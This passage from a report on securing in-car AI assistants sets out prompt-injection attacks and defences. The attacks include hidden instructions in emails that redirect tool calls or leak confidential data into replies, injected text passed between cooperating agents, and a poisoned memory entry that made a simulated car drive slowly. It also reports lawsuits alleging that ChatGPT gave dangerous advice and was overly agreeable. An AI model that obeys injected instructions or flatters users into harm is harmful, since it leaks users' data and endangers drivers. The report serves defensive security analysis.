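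In a car, the design could also protect the driver's privacy. Extracting a number from an email is easier than writing a plan, so a small model on the head unit could do it. The provider of the large cloud model would then receive the driver's spoken request but none of the driver's mail.

### How much CaMeL blocks and how much it breaks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel accounts. Some of the data contains hidden instructions from attackers. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The paper's own system completed 59. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's code to fit their test, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, but repeats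 this figure from earlier work.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which the tools are divided among several agents and a coordinating agent delegates work to them. They switched off CaMeL's data policies because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary, so their results reflect only the protection from fixing the plan in advance. They ran 949 attacks against each model in each configuration.

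| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, with or without CaMeL. The result without CaMeL may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak for this model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested. With CaMeL, by contrast, no wording in an email can add a tool call to a single agent's plan, provided that the interpreter has no bugs.

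Another benchmark has 112 professional tasks, which a coordinator divides among four specialised agents. On it, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The loss will probably continue to shrink as models get better at planning, but some of it comes from the design. The privileged model must write code for data it has not seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. It also can't look at a result and then decide what to do. A driver who says "deal with my email while I drive" needs the assistant to do that, because a plan based on the request alone could not be very useful.

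These controls can also slow the assistant down. Tallam and Miller estimate, based on response times for GPT-4, that having a quarantined model examine ten emails could add more than ten seconds. Caching common plans would save some of that time. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. Willison considers this a serious burden and is particularly nervous about leaving it to users.

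CaMeL evaluates its policies at each tool call, so a rule about the whole task is hard to express. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose assistant must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Similarly, a car's assistant might have to shut any window it opened to clear the windscreen before it reports that it is done. The assistant would break this rule by leaving out a tool call, so none of the calls it did make would violate the rule.

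CaMeL may also detect a forbidden step only after carrying out the earlier ones, for instance after cancelling a meeting but before booking the new time. CaMeLoT therefore checks the entire plan before the first tool call. It translates the program into a diagram of all possible states and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes it to the model, which can then repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

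CaMeL treats the user's words as trustworthy. If a passenger asks the assistant to read out the driver's mail, or the speech recogniser mishears a name, CaMeL will execute a plan that the driver didn't want.

### When one assistant instructs another

The few attacks in the table that still succeeded all exploited the handover between agents. The coordinator correctly treated a piece of text as untrusted, but then included it in a written request to another agent. That agent assumed the whole request came from its user and based its plan on it. The system therefore carried out the attacker's instruction even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

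Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a system has at least two such agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted text, and the agents can pass results from one tool to another, then outside text can change the plan for at least one request. Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately, as a parameterised query does for a database. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. No attack succeeded against this version. It lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

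Such handovers already happen in cars. Cerence's work assistant gives drivers voice access to Microsoft's Copilot, so a request can pass through software from two companies. Even if both companies used CaMeL, the driver would be protected only if they also agreed on how to mark which words came from the driver and which from an email.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one example of a broader approach. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend limiting what agents can do, so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger an action with harmful consequences, and describe six ways to do this.

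| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Very little through emails or documents |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about their own document |
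| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, and handles its results without reading them | Falsify those results |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's words once it has turned them into a query | Influence the query, but not the final reply |

The last pattern guards against dishonest users. In the paper's example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to get it to offer a large discount. The software turns the request into a database search and then removes the customer's text, so the model that writes the reply never receives the customer's argument for a discount.

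An action selector would be enough to turn up the heat, but it could not handle the condition about Anna because it never receives the text of her email. A carmaker could combine patterns, using an action selector for the vehicle's functions and a program for mail and calendar. Instructions injected through an email would then have no way to control the windows.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from planning in advance, since the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. The measured losses suggest this is optimistic, at least for the models tested so far. The researchers also caution that a fixed plan doesn't protect the contents of a message. If the user replies to an attacker's email, hidden instructions could still make the model include confidential details in the reply.

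### Air conditioning and open windows

The patterns keep outsiders from redirecting an assistant, but they don't help a driver whose assistant fails to follow a rule, as models often do in *CAR-bench*. Bouchekir and colleagues tried to catch such failures with code. A model drafts each reply and each set of tool calls, and their system checks the draft and returns it with corrections before anything reaches the driver or the car. Their competition entry beat the baseline only narrowly.

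One rule in the benchmark says that when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close all windows that are open more than 20%. At the start of the conversation, a model translates this sentence into a form that a program can evaluate. It specifies which tool reports the window positions, which values to compare, the comparison ("greater than"), the threshold (20) and the remedy (close that window). The program then calculates:

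Missing actions = {close w : position of w > 20%} − actions already taken or in the draft

Suppose the draft contains only the command to turn on the air conditioning.

| Window | Position | Missing action |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 25% | Close |
| Front passenger | 100% | Close |
| One rear window | 0% | None |
| Other rear window | 10% | None |

The program sends the draft back with the two missing commands written out, so the model only has to copy them. The program checks the positions the windows would have after the draft takes effect. If the model had proposed starting the air conditioning and opening every window halfway, all four would count as 50% open, and the program would require the model to close them.

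Another 25 checks cover more general mistakes. One rejects a navigation command if its destination code never appeared in an earlier tool result, because the model must have invented it. Another compares the reply with the tool calls, so the assistant can't say it has closed the windows unless it has.

| | Organisers' baseline | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once in three tries | 66.7% | 80.0% |
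| Tasks solved in all three tries | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Text processed per try | 82,000 tokens | 362,000 tokens |
| Time per turn | 3.2 seconds | 19.2 seconds |

Of the 30 tasks, the system solved 24 at least once and 16 every time, compared with 20 and 15 for the baseline. The difference of one task in those solved every time is too small to show that the checks made the assistant more consistent. Bouchekir and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8, while the baseline was GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the gain, or some hidden loss, may come from the model. The 19-second wait for a reply is also longer than most drivers would accept for a request about the air conditioning.

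The checks worked best on the ten tasks in which a tool or some data was missing. The assistant solved all ten at least once and seven every time. Code can look up whether a tool exists. On the ten ambiguous requests, the assistant solved eight at least once but only four every time. Code can verify that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

The system is also less strict than it sounds. If one of the 25 checks crashes, the system treats the draft as having passed it, whereas refusal by default would block the draft. After a set number of revisions, the model may get one last chance to fix its draft, and the system then releases the result without checking it again. This keeps the assistant from getting stuck and is probably the right choice in a competition, but a security control should not release output it hasn't fully checked.

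A carmaker could handle the windows more simply by having the air conditioning software close them whenever the air conditioning starts. The rule would then apply to the assistant, the phone app and the dashboard button, without relying on a model to recall or translate it. The engineers would still have to allow for exceptions, since the benchmark's policy lets a driver open a window wide with the air conditioning on after confirming that they want to.

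### A Copilot rule that skipped two folders

Fixed rules should be tested in the same way as guardrails. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed, and may still make the wrong decision about those.

In early 2026, a rule in Microsoft 365 failed even though it had the information it needed. Companies had set the rule to keep emails with a confidential label away from Copilot, but Copilot Chat still used such emails in its answers if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros, and Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory of 3 February. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by the 24th. It later told the BBC that it had updated the configuration for business customers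 worldwide, GMX reports.

Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. This is plausible, because the users had written the emails themselves. But the rule was meant to keep the text from the assistant. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with a policy that did not work in two folders. It did not say how many customers were affected.

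This code consistently failed to act on the label in two folders and apparently nowhere else, whereas a model fails occasionally and in ways that are hard to predict. A consistent fault is easier to find and to fix permanently, and Office365ITPros remarks that the Sent Items folder seems an obvious place to test. Until someone finds the fault, though, it can affect every customer who relies on the rule, and the answers look normal.

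### A slow car that passed the safety check

A fixed rule can also work as written and still fail to catch harm. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, simulated a vehicle in which one AI agent remembers the driver's preferences and another proposes how to drive. A safety check that uses no AI and keeps no memory then compares each proposal with fixed limits on matters such as acceleration, distance to other cars and traffic law.

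The researchers added a false entry to the first agent's memory, suggesting that the car should stay below about 45 km/h. In eight scenarios, some of them urgent, the proposed speeds fell from between 80 and 90 km/h to between 30 and 60. The safety check approved all the lower speeds, because a slow car broke none of its limits. False reports of roadworks had a similar effect, reducing one proposed speed from about 90 km/h to 36 and another, on a residential street, from 45 to 9.

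The agents ran on Llama 3.1, an older model, and no real car was involved. A stronger model might have flagged the entry as suspect, but the weakness in the safety check doesn't depend on the model. A car doing 36 km/h on a fast road can be hit from behind, yet the same speed is right in a traffic jam or at real roadworks. A minimum speed would therefore block some correct decisions, because the check has no information about why the car is slow.

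A label like CaMeL's could supply part of the missing information by recording that the memory entry came from an email. A policy could then stop that entry from affecting the car's speed. The label would not help if false reports of roadworks came from a source that there was good reason to trust. Eslami and Yu still want a fixed check as the final barrier, because it would block a proposal to drive dangerously fast regardless of what information the agents had accepted.

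### Asking the driver

When neither the model nor a rule can settle whether to allow an action, the software can ask the user. CaMeL does this when an email address comes from an untrusted source, and the benchmark's policy requires it before the assistant sends an email. The code blocks the action until the user answers, so a misled model cannot skip the question. The quality of the decision then depends on how carefully the user considers the request.

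Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider reviewing an email before it is sent a light burden on a desktop computer but a much heavier one over a voice interface. A reader can check the recipient, text and attachment in a few seconds, whereas a driver has to listen to all of it and remember the beginning while watching the road. The assistant may shorten the question to "Shall I send it?", which leaves out the details the driver would need to notice an attack. Even a careful reader may miss data that an attacker has hidden in invisible characters.

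Repeated requests for confirmation make matters worse. If an assistant asks for confirmation 20 times a week and the one malicious request comes after ten years, the driver will already have answered more than 10,000 harmless questions, nearly always with yes. Willison points out that even experts lapse, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Eslami and Yu add that an attacker could deliberately provoke more questions than a driver can handle, and that the assistant might then store the hurried answers as preferences. They rate this among the least severe of 15 threats, with at most 8 points on a scale from 4 to 16, but the ratings are their own judgement, not measurements.

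Asking the user for confirmation less often would help. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels. The assistant could read harmless data without asking, would need a quick confirmation to change something in the user's own files based on untrusted data, and would need a second proof of identity for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against exempting messages to coworkers, even though these keep data inside the company, because an attacker could use such a message to get a coworker to approve something dangerous.

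The wording of the question also matters, because a misled model that writes it can make a harmful action sound routine. Ordinary software could build the question from the tool call itself, for example "Forward 214 emails to an address you have never written to?" A driver might hesitate at that even in traffic. For the most serious actions, the car could wait until it is parked and then show the details on the screen. Forwarding a mailbox can almost always wait that long, although moving the meeting with Anna can't.

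## What guardrails add when other defences are in place

Suppose a carmaker has secured everything outside the model in its in-car assistant. The assistant's access token only allows it to read mail and edit the calendar, ordinary code checks every tool call, and nobody has stolen a password. On the motorway, the driver says, "My chest feels tight and my arm is numb, but I'd like to get home first." The assistant replies that it is probably a strained muscle. A permission check can't stop this reply, because the driver is allowed to ask and the assistant needs no private data or tool call to answer.

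### Harm that consists of the reply

Only guardrails act on what an assistant tells an authorised user. If a driver reports a possible heart attack, a system prompt and safety training can make the model more likely to tell them to pull over and call an ambulance, and an output filter can hold back a reply that plays down the danger. Strong models seem to handle clear emergencies well. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro both chose correctly in all 16 emergencies among the voice commands that Afroze and colleagues wrote, although a perfect score on 16 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 17%.

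Harmful replies are also the subject of lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. The states rely on consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They want courts to order changes to the product and award penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The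 states still have to prove their allegations.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The company said the version for teenagers has safeguards to reduce their exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit sexual content. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. Even with that average, a few may spend hours on it, and they are probably the ones most at risk.

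Two of the protections that OpenAI lists, parental controls and break reminders, are not guardrails in the sense used here. Ordinary code can count the minutes and show a reminder whatever the conversation is about. Such measures reduce how much a vulnerable person uses the chatbot, but they don't make any reply safer. A company could also keep teenagers out, but they would then lose the homework help that many of them want.

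The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it. If that is true, training caused part of the harm that other training and filters were supposed to prevent. A filter that doesn't take the whole conversation into account could easily miss this kind of harm, because a reply that agrees with a deluded user may look like ordinary sympathy. Stricter filters can also be dangerous, since one that blocked every mention of suicide would block replies that give the number of a suicide crisis line.

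### Permitted actions with bad consequences

Guardrails can also help when the assistant acts within its permissions. Suppose a driver asks an assistant that can send mail to write a threatening message to a former partner. The request meets every fixed rule, because the recipient is in the driver's contacts and the driver confirms the text. A model with good safety training would still decline to write it. The refusal protects the former partner only a little, since the driver can type the same message on a phone.

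Guardrails help more when the user is unaware of the attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a case in which hidden instructions in an email make the model add confidential details to a reply. Access limits don't help much here, because the assistant needs both the details and the ability to reply for its ordinary work. A model that ignores the hidden instructions prevents the leak, and a filter that compares the draft with the user's request might catch it.

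A filter can also provide an early warning. If the model ignores an attacker's email, it writes no forbidden tool call, so the code that checks those calls has nothing to record, but a filter on incoming mail may still flag the email. A single flag is weak evidence, but the same flag on near-identical emails to 500 drivers would show the carmaker that someone was trying to attack its cars.

### When two layers multiply

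Companies often justify a guardrail as one layer among several. Whether another layer helps much depends on which attacks it stops. For two defences, A and B:

Share of attacks that pass both = share that A misses × share of those that B also misses

Suppose each defence misses 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, A misses 100, and everything depends on what B does with those.

| Of the 100 attacks that A misses, B stops | Attacks that pass both | Combined miss rate |
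|---|---|---|
| 100 (B covers A's gaps) | 0 | 0% |
| 90 (failures are independent) | 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 5% |
| 0 (both miss the same attacks) | 100 | 10% |

Multiplying the miss rates of two defences, 10% × 10% = 1%, assumes that an attack which has passed the first is no harder for the second to catch than any other. This assumption often fails, even when the defences are unrelated, because some attacks are harder to recognise. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks use unusual wording, and two filters each catch all the ordinary attacks but miss half of the unusual ones at random. Each filter misses 10% of all attacks, but together they miss a quarter of the unusual ones, which is 50 attacks, or 5% of the total. A third filter of the same quality would lower the rate to 2.5%, whereas multiplication would predict 0.1%.

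False alarms, by contrast, add up most when the filters make different mistakes. If two filters always agree, the second causes no additional false alarms and stops no additional attacks.

Two language models that read the same text are probably among the pairs of defences most likely to fail together, because they have learned from similar data and a wording that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other. They can still fail on different attacks. Anthropic's probe and its separate filter model, for example, tend to make different mistakes. A carmaker can measure the overlap by running both defences on the same collection of attacks and counting those that pass both. This count cannot be worked out from the two separate miss rates.

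A content filter and a permission check fail for different reasons. A filter may miss an attack because of its wording, but wording doesn't affect a permission check, which fails when somebody grants too much access or makes a mistake in the code. If a model obeys 0.21% of malicious emails, the average rate for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's test, and one account in 100 mistakenly lets the assistant forward mail, then about one malicious email in 48,000 would lead to a forwarded mailbox. Multiplying the two rates is reasonable at least when the mistakes in different drivers' accounts are unrelated. If the carmaker copied one wrong setting to every car, the permission check would protect none of them, leaving only the model's resistance.

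Some requests get past both, such as one from a thief who has signed in as the driver, or a question that brings up the forgotten salary list.

| Pair of defences | What could get past both |
|---|---|
| Two language models reading the same text | Unusual wording, or a kind of attack missing from both models' training |
| Content filter and permission check | A stolen sign-in, or a file that too many people may open |
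| Permission check and the user's confirmation | A harmful action within the permissions that sounds routine |

A robust model can also cover a gap in a fixed design, though the difference was small in the tests of CaMeL. A few attacks succeeded through the handover between agents with GPT-4.1 but none did with Claude Fable 5, presumably because the newer model ignored the instructions that reached it.

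### What the breach records contain

A company deciding which layers matter most would want to know how attackers usually get in. Two large annual studies collect this information. The research firm Ponemon Institute conducts one of them for IBM, which analyses the results and also sells security products. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) describes the sample as 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. They come from 17 industries and 16 countries, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

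About 21% of the breaches studied involved AI systems, up from 13% a year earlier, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). This category covers any compromise of AI systems, their training data or their infrastructure, so it is much broader than breaches of assistants. The study includes only companies that had a breach of some kind, so the figure is not the share of all companies that had an AI-related breach.

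The most common causes of these AI breaches were outside the model. Compromised plug-ins, applications and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange requests) accounted for 27%, and badly configured cloud services for another 27%. This partly supports Karimi and Kaleck's claim that attackers use weaker links around the model. However, the two causes account for at most 54% of the breaches, and a compromised plug-in could itself carry malicious text to a model. Prompt injection was also among the most expensive kinds of attack on AI systems, costing an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). That average doesn't show how often prompt injection happened.

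IBM also reports that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI, while 40% of all organisations in the study had controls on their models and data. Together, these percentages allow a rough comparison.

| Access controls on AI | Organisations | Of these, with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | about 241 | about 10 (4%) |
| No | about 361 | about 116 (32%) |

Organisations without controls thus had AI breaches about eight times as often as those with them. This doesn't prove that the controls prevented the breaches. A company that limits access to its AI systems is probably careful in other ways too, and one that has just had a breach has good reason to conclude that its controls were not "proper". The two percentages may also be based on different questions. Still, such a large difference is hard to explain by these problems alone.

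The credentials that programs use are another weak spot. According to Baker Donelson, only 46% of the organisations secure machine identities, such as keys and service accounts, in their AI systems. Of those, 39% use dedicated software or procedures for managing secrets, which is about 18% of the whole sample. Such credentials give an assistant access to other services, as the stolen Drift tokens did.

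Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on a much larger collection from almost a hundred contributors, including security firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. More than 22,000 of the incidents were breaches, in which someone confirmed that an unauthorised party obtained data.

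Verizon's report covers breaches of all kinds of systems, not assistants in particular. Software flaws were the starting point in 31% of the breaches for which Verizon compared entry routes, and stolen or misused credentials in 13%, down from 22% the year before. Part of that drop comes from a new category for attackers who use a false pretext to persuade a victim to do something, which overlaps with credential abuse. Without the new category, the credential figure would have been 16%. An intruder who gets in through a software flaw may also then find a password that opens everything else. Credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of the breaches, more than any other method on Verizon's list.

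Intruders often gain further privileges without exploiting a software flaw. According to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, this happened in 83% of the incidents in which someone increased their privileges. CIS, a nonprofit that publishes recommended security settings, attributes these cases to bad configuration, excessive permissions and misused credentials, which least privilege is meant to reduce.

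Some of Verizon's data supports checking text. The share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices, with or without permission, rose from 15% to 45% in a year, and 67% of users reach AI services through accounts that don't belong to the company. If an employee pastes source code into a personal chatbot account, the company's permission checks don't help, because the employee is allowed to open the code. The code also doesn't pass through the guardrails on the company's own assistant. A filter on the employee's computer might stop the leak, and Verizon learned about such leaks from this kind of software.

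Both collections end before the latest increase in attacks. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combine automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Three weeks earlier, its head, Richard Horne, had attributed the danger to weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

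If so, ordinary security work such as repairing known flaws deserves priority, and many companies are behind with it. Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited. Guardrails on a car's assistant would not stop an AI agent from breaking into the carmaker's server. Guardrails on the attacker's own model might stop it, but the attacker can choose an open model and remove its safety training.

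### What the records leave out

These figures aren't enough to determine how much a company should spend on guardrails. Verizon acknowledges that many breaches go unreported and that victims haven't yet discovered many others. Misuse of an assistant may be especially hard to notice, because an answer that reveals a confidential salary looks like any other answer, whereas a server break-in can leave traces in logs.

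The definitions of a breach exclude some harms. When ChatGPT gives a user dangerous medical advice, no unauthorised party obtains any data, so the event is not a breach. Verizon's breach count would stay the same even if every allegation in the eight lawsuits were true. Breach records therefore mostly cover harms that access control can prevent and omit those that only guardrails address. A company that set its budget by these records alone would underestimate the value of guardrails.

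Past attacks on assistants may also be a poor guide to future ones, because until recently few assistants could read mail and act on it. SQL injection was similarly rare while few websites depended on databases. The number of prompt injections in records from 2025 is little help in predicting how many there will be in a year when most new cars have an assistant with access to the driver's mailbox.

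### Where the next effort should go

Security researchers disagree about whether to concentrate on making models harder to mislead or to assume that someone will mislead them and restrict what they can reach. A simple formula shows what each approach changes:

Expected damage = number of attempts × success rate × damage per success

Attacks succeed less often against a more robust model, and restricting the assistant's access reduces the damage they can do. The table applies OpenAI's average attack success rates for two of its models to 100,000 malicious emails, each sent to a different driver.

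| Success rate | Assistant may forward mail | Assistant may only move meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3,770 mailboxes exposed | 3,770 meetings moved |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 210 mailboxes exposed | 210 meetings moved |

Restricting access reduces a serious loss to a nuisance with either model. Replacing the model cuts each kind of harm to about an eighteenth of its previous level but doesn't eliminate either.

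OpenAI tries to improve the model itself by training it to resist injected instructions. The best argument for this approach is that it protects everything the model does, including its replies and functions that nobody has thought to write a rule for. It also lets the assistant handle requests such as "deal with my email while I drive", which fixed designs like CaMeL handle poorly. Another reason to work on the model itself is that Ball and colleagues proved that fast external filters have limits.

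David C of the NCSC argues for restricting access, and his best argument is that a limit also holds against attacks nobody has invented yet. An engineer can check an access token's scope and know that the mail provider will refuse to forward anything, but can't be as certain about what a model will write by inspecting the model. The limit also applies when the model makes a mistake without being attacked. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, likewise recommends least privilege for AI agents, because it expects attackers to exploit an agent's broad but legitimate permissions.

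Each side can point to a weakness in the other's case. Limits on permissions can fail when the code or settings behind them are wrong, as Microsoft's skipped folders and Meta's missing address check showed. Attack success rates come from known attacks, and attackers who study a new model may do better. The two positions are still compatible, since OpenAI can restrict an agent that it has trained well, and David C accepts that training and filters make attacks harder.

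Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who has to act. A carmaker that rents a model can't retrain it, but can choose a more robust one, improve the prompt and add filters. It fully controls only the tools and permissions it grants. Removing the assistant's permission to forward mail takes little work and ends the risk of it forwarding mail it shouldn't, while the benefit of another paragraph in the system prompt is hard to predict. Once the assistant has only the access that drivers use every day, further restrictions would break requests like moving the meeting with Anna, so a more robust model becomes the better option.

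How soon a carmaker reaches that point depends on what drivers ask for. If they mostly give specific commands, narrow permissions and fixed plans hardly limit them. If they want an assistant that handles their correspondence on its own, it needs broad access, and its safety will depend much more on the model's judgement.
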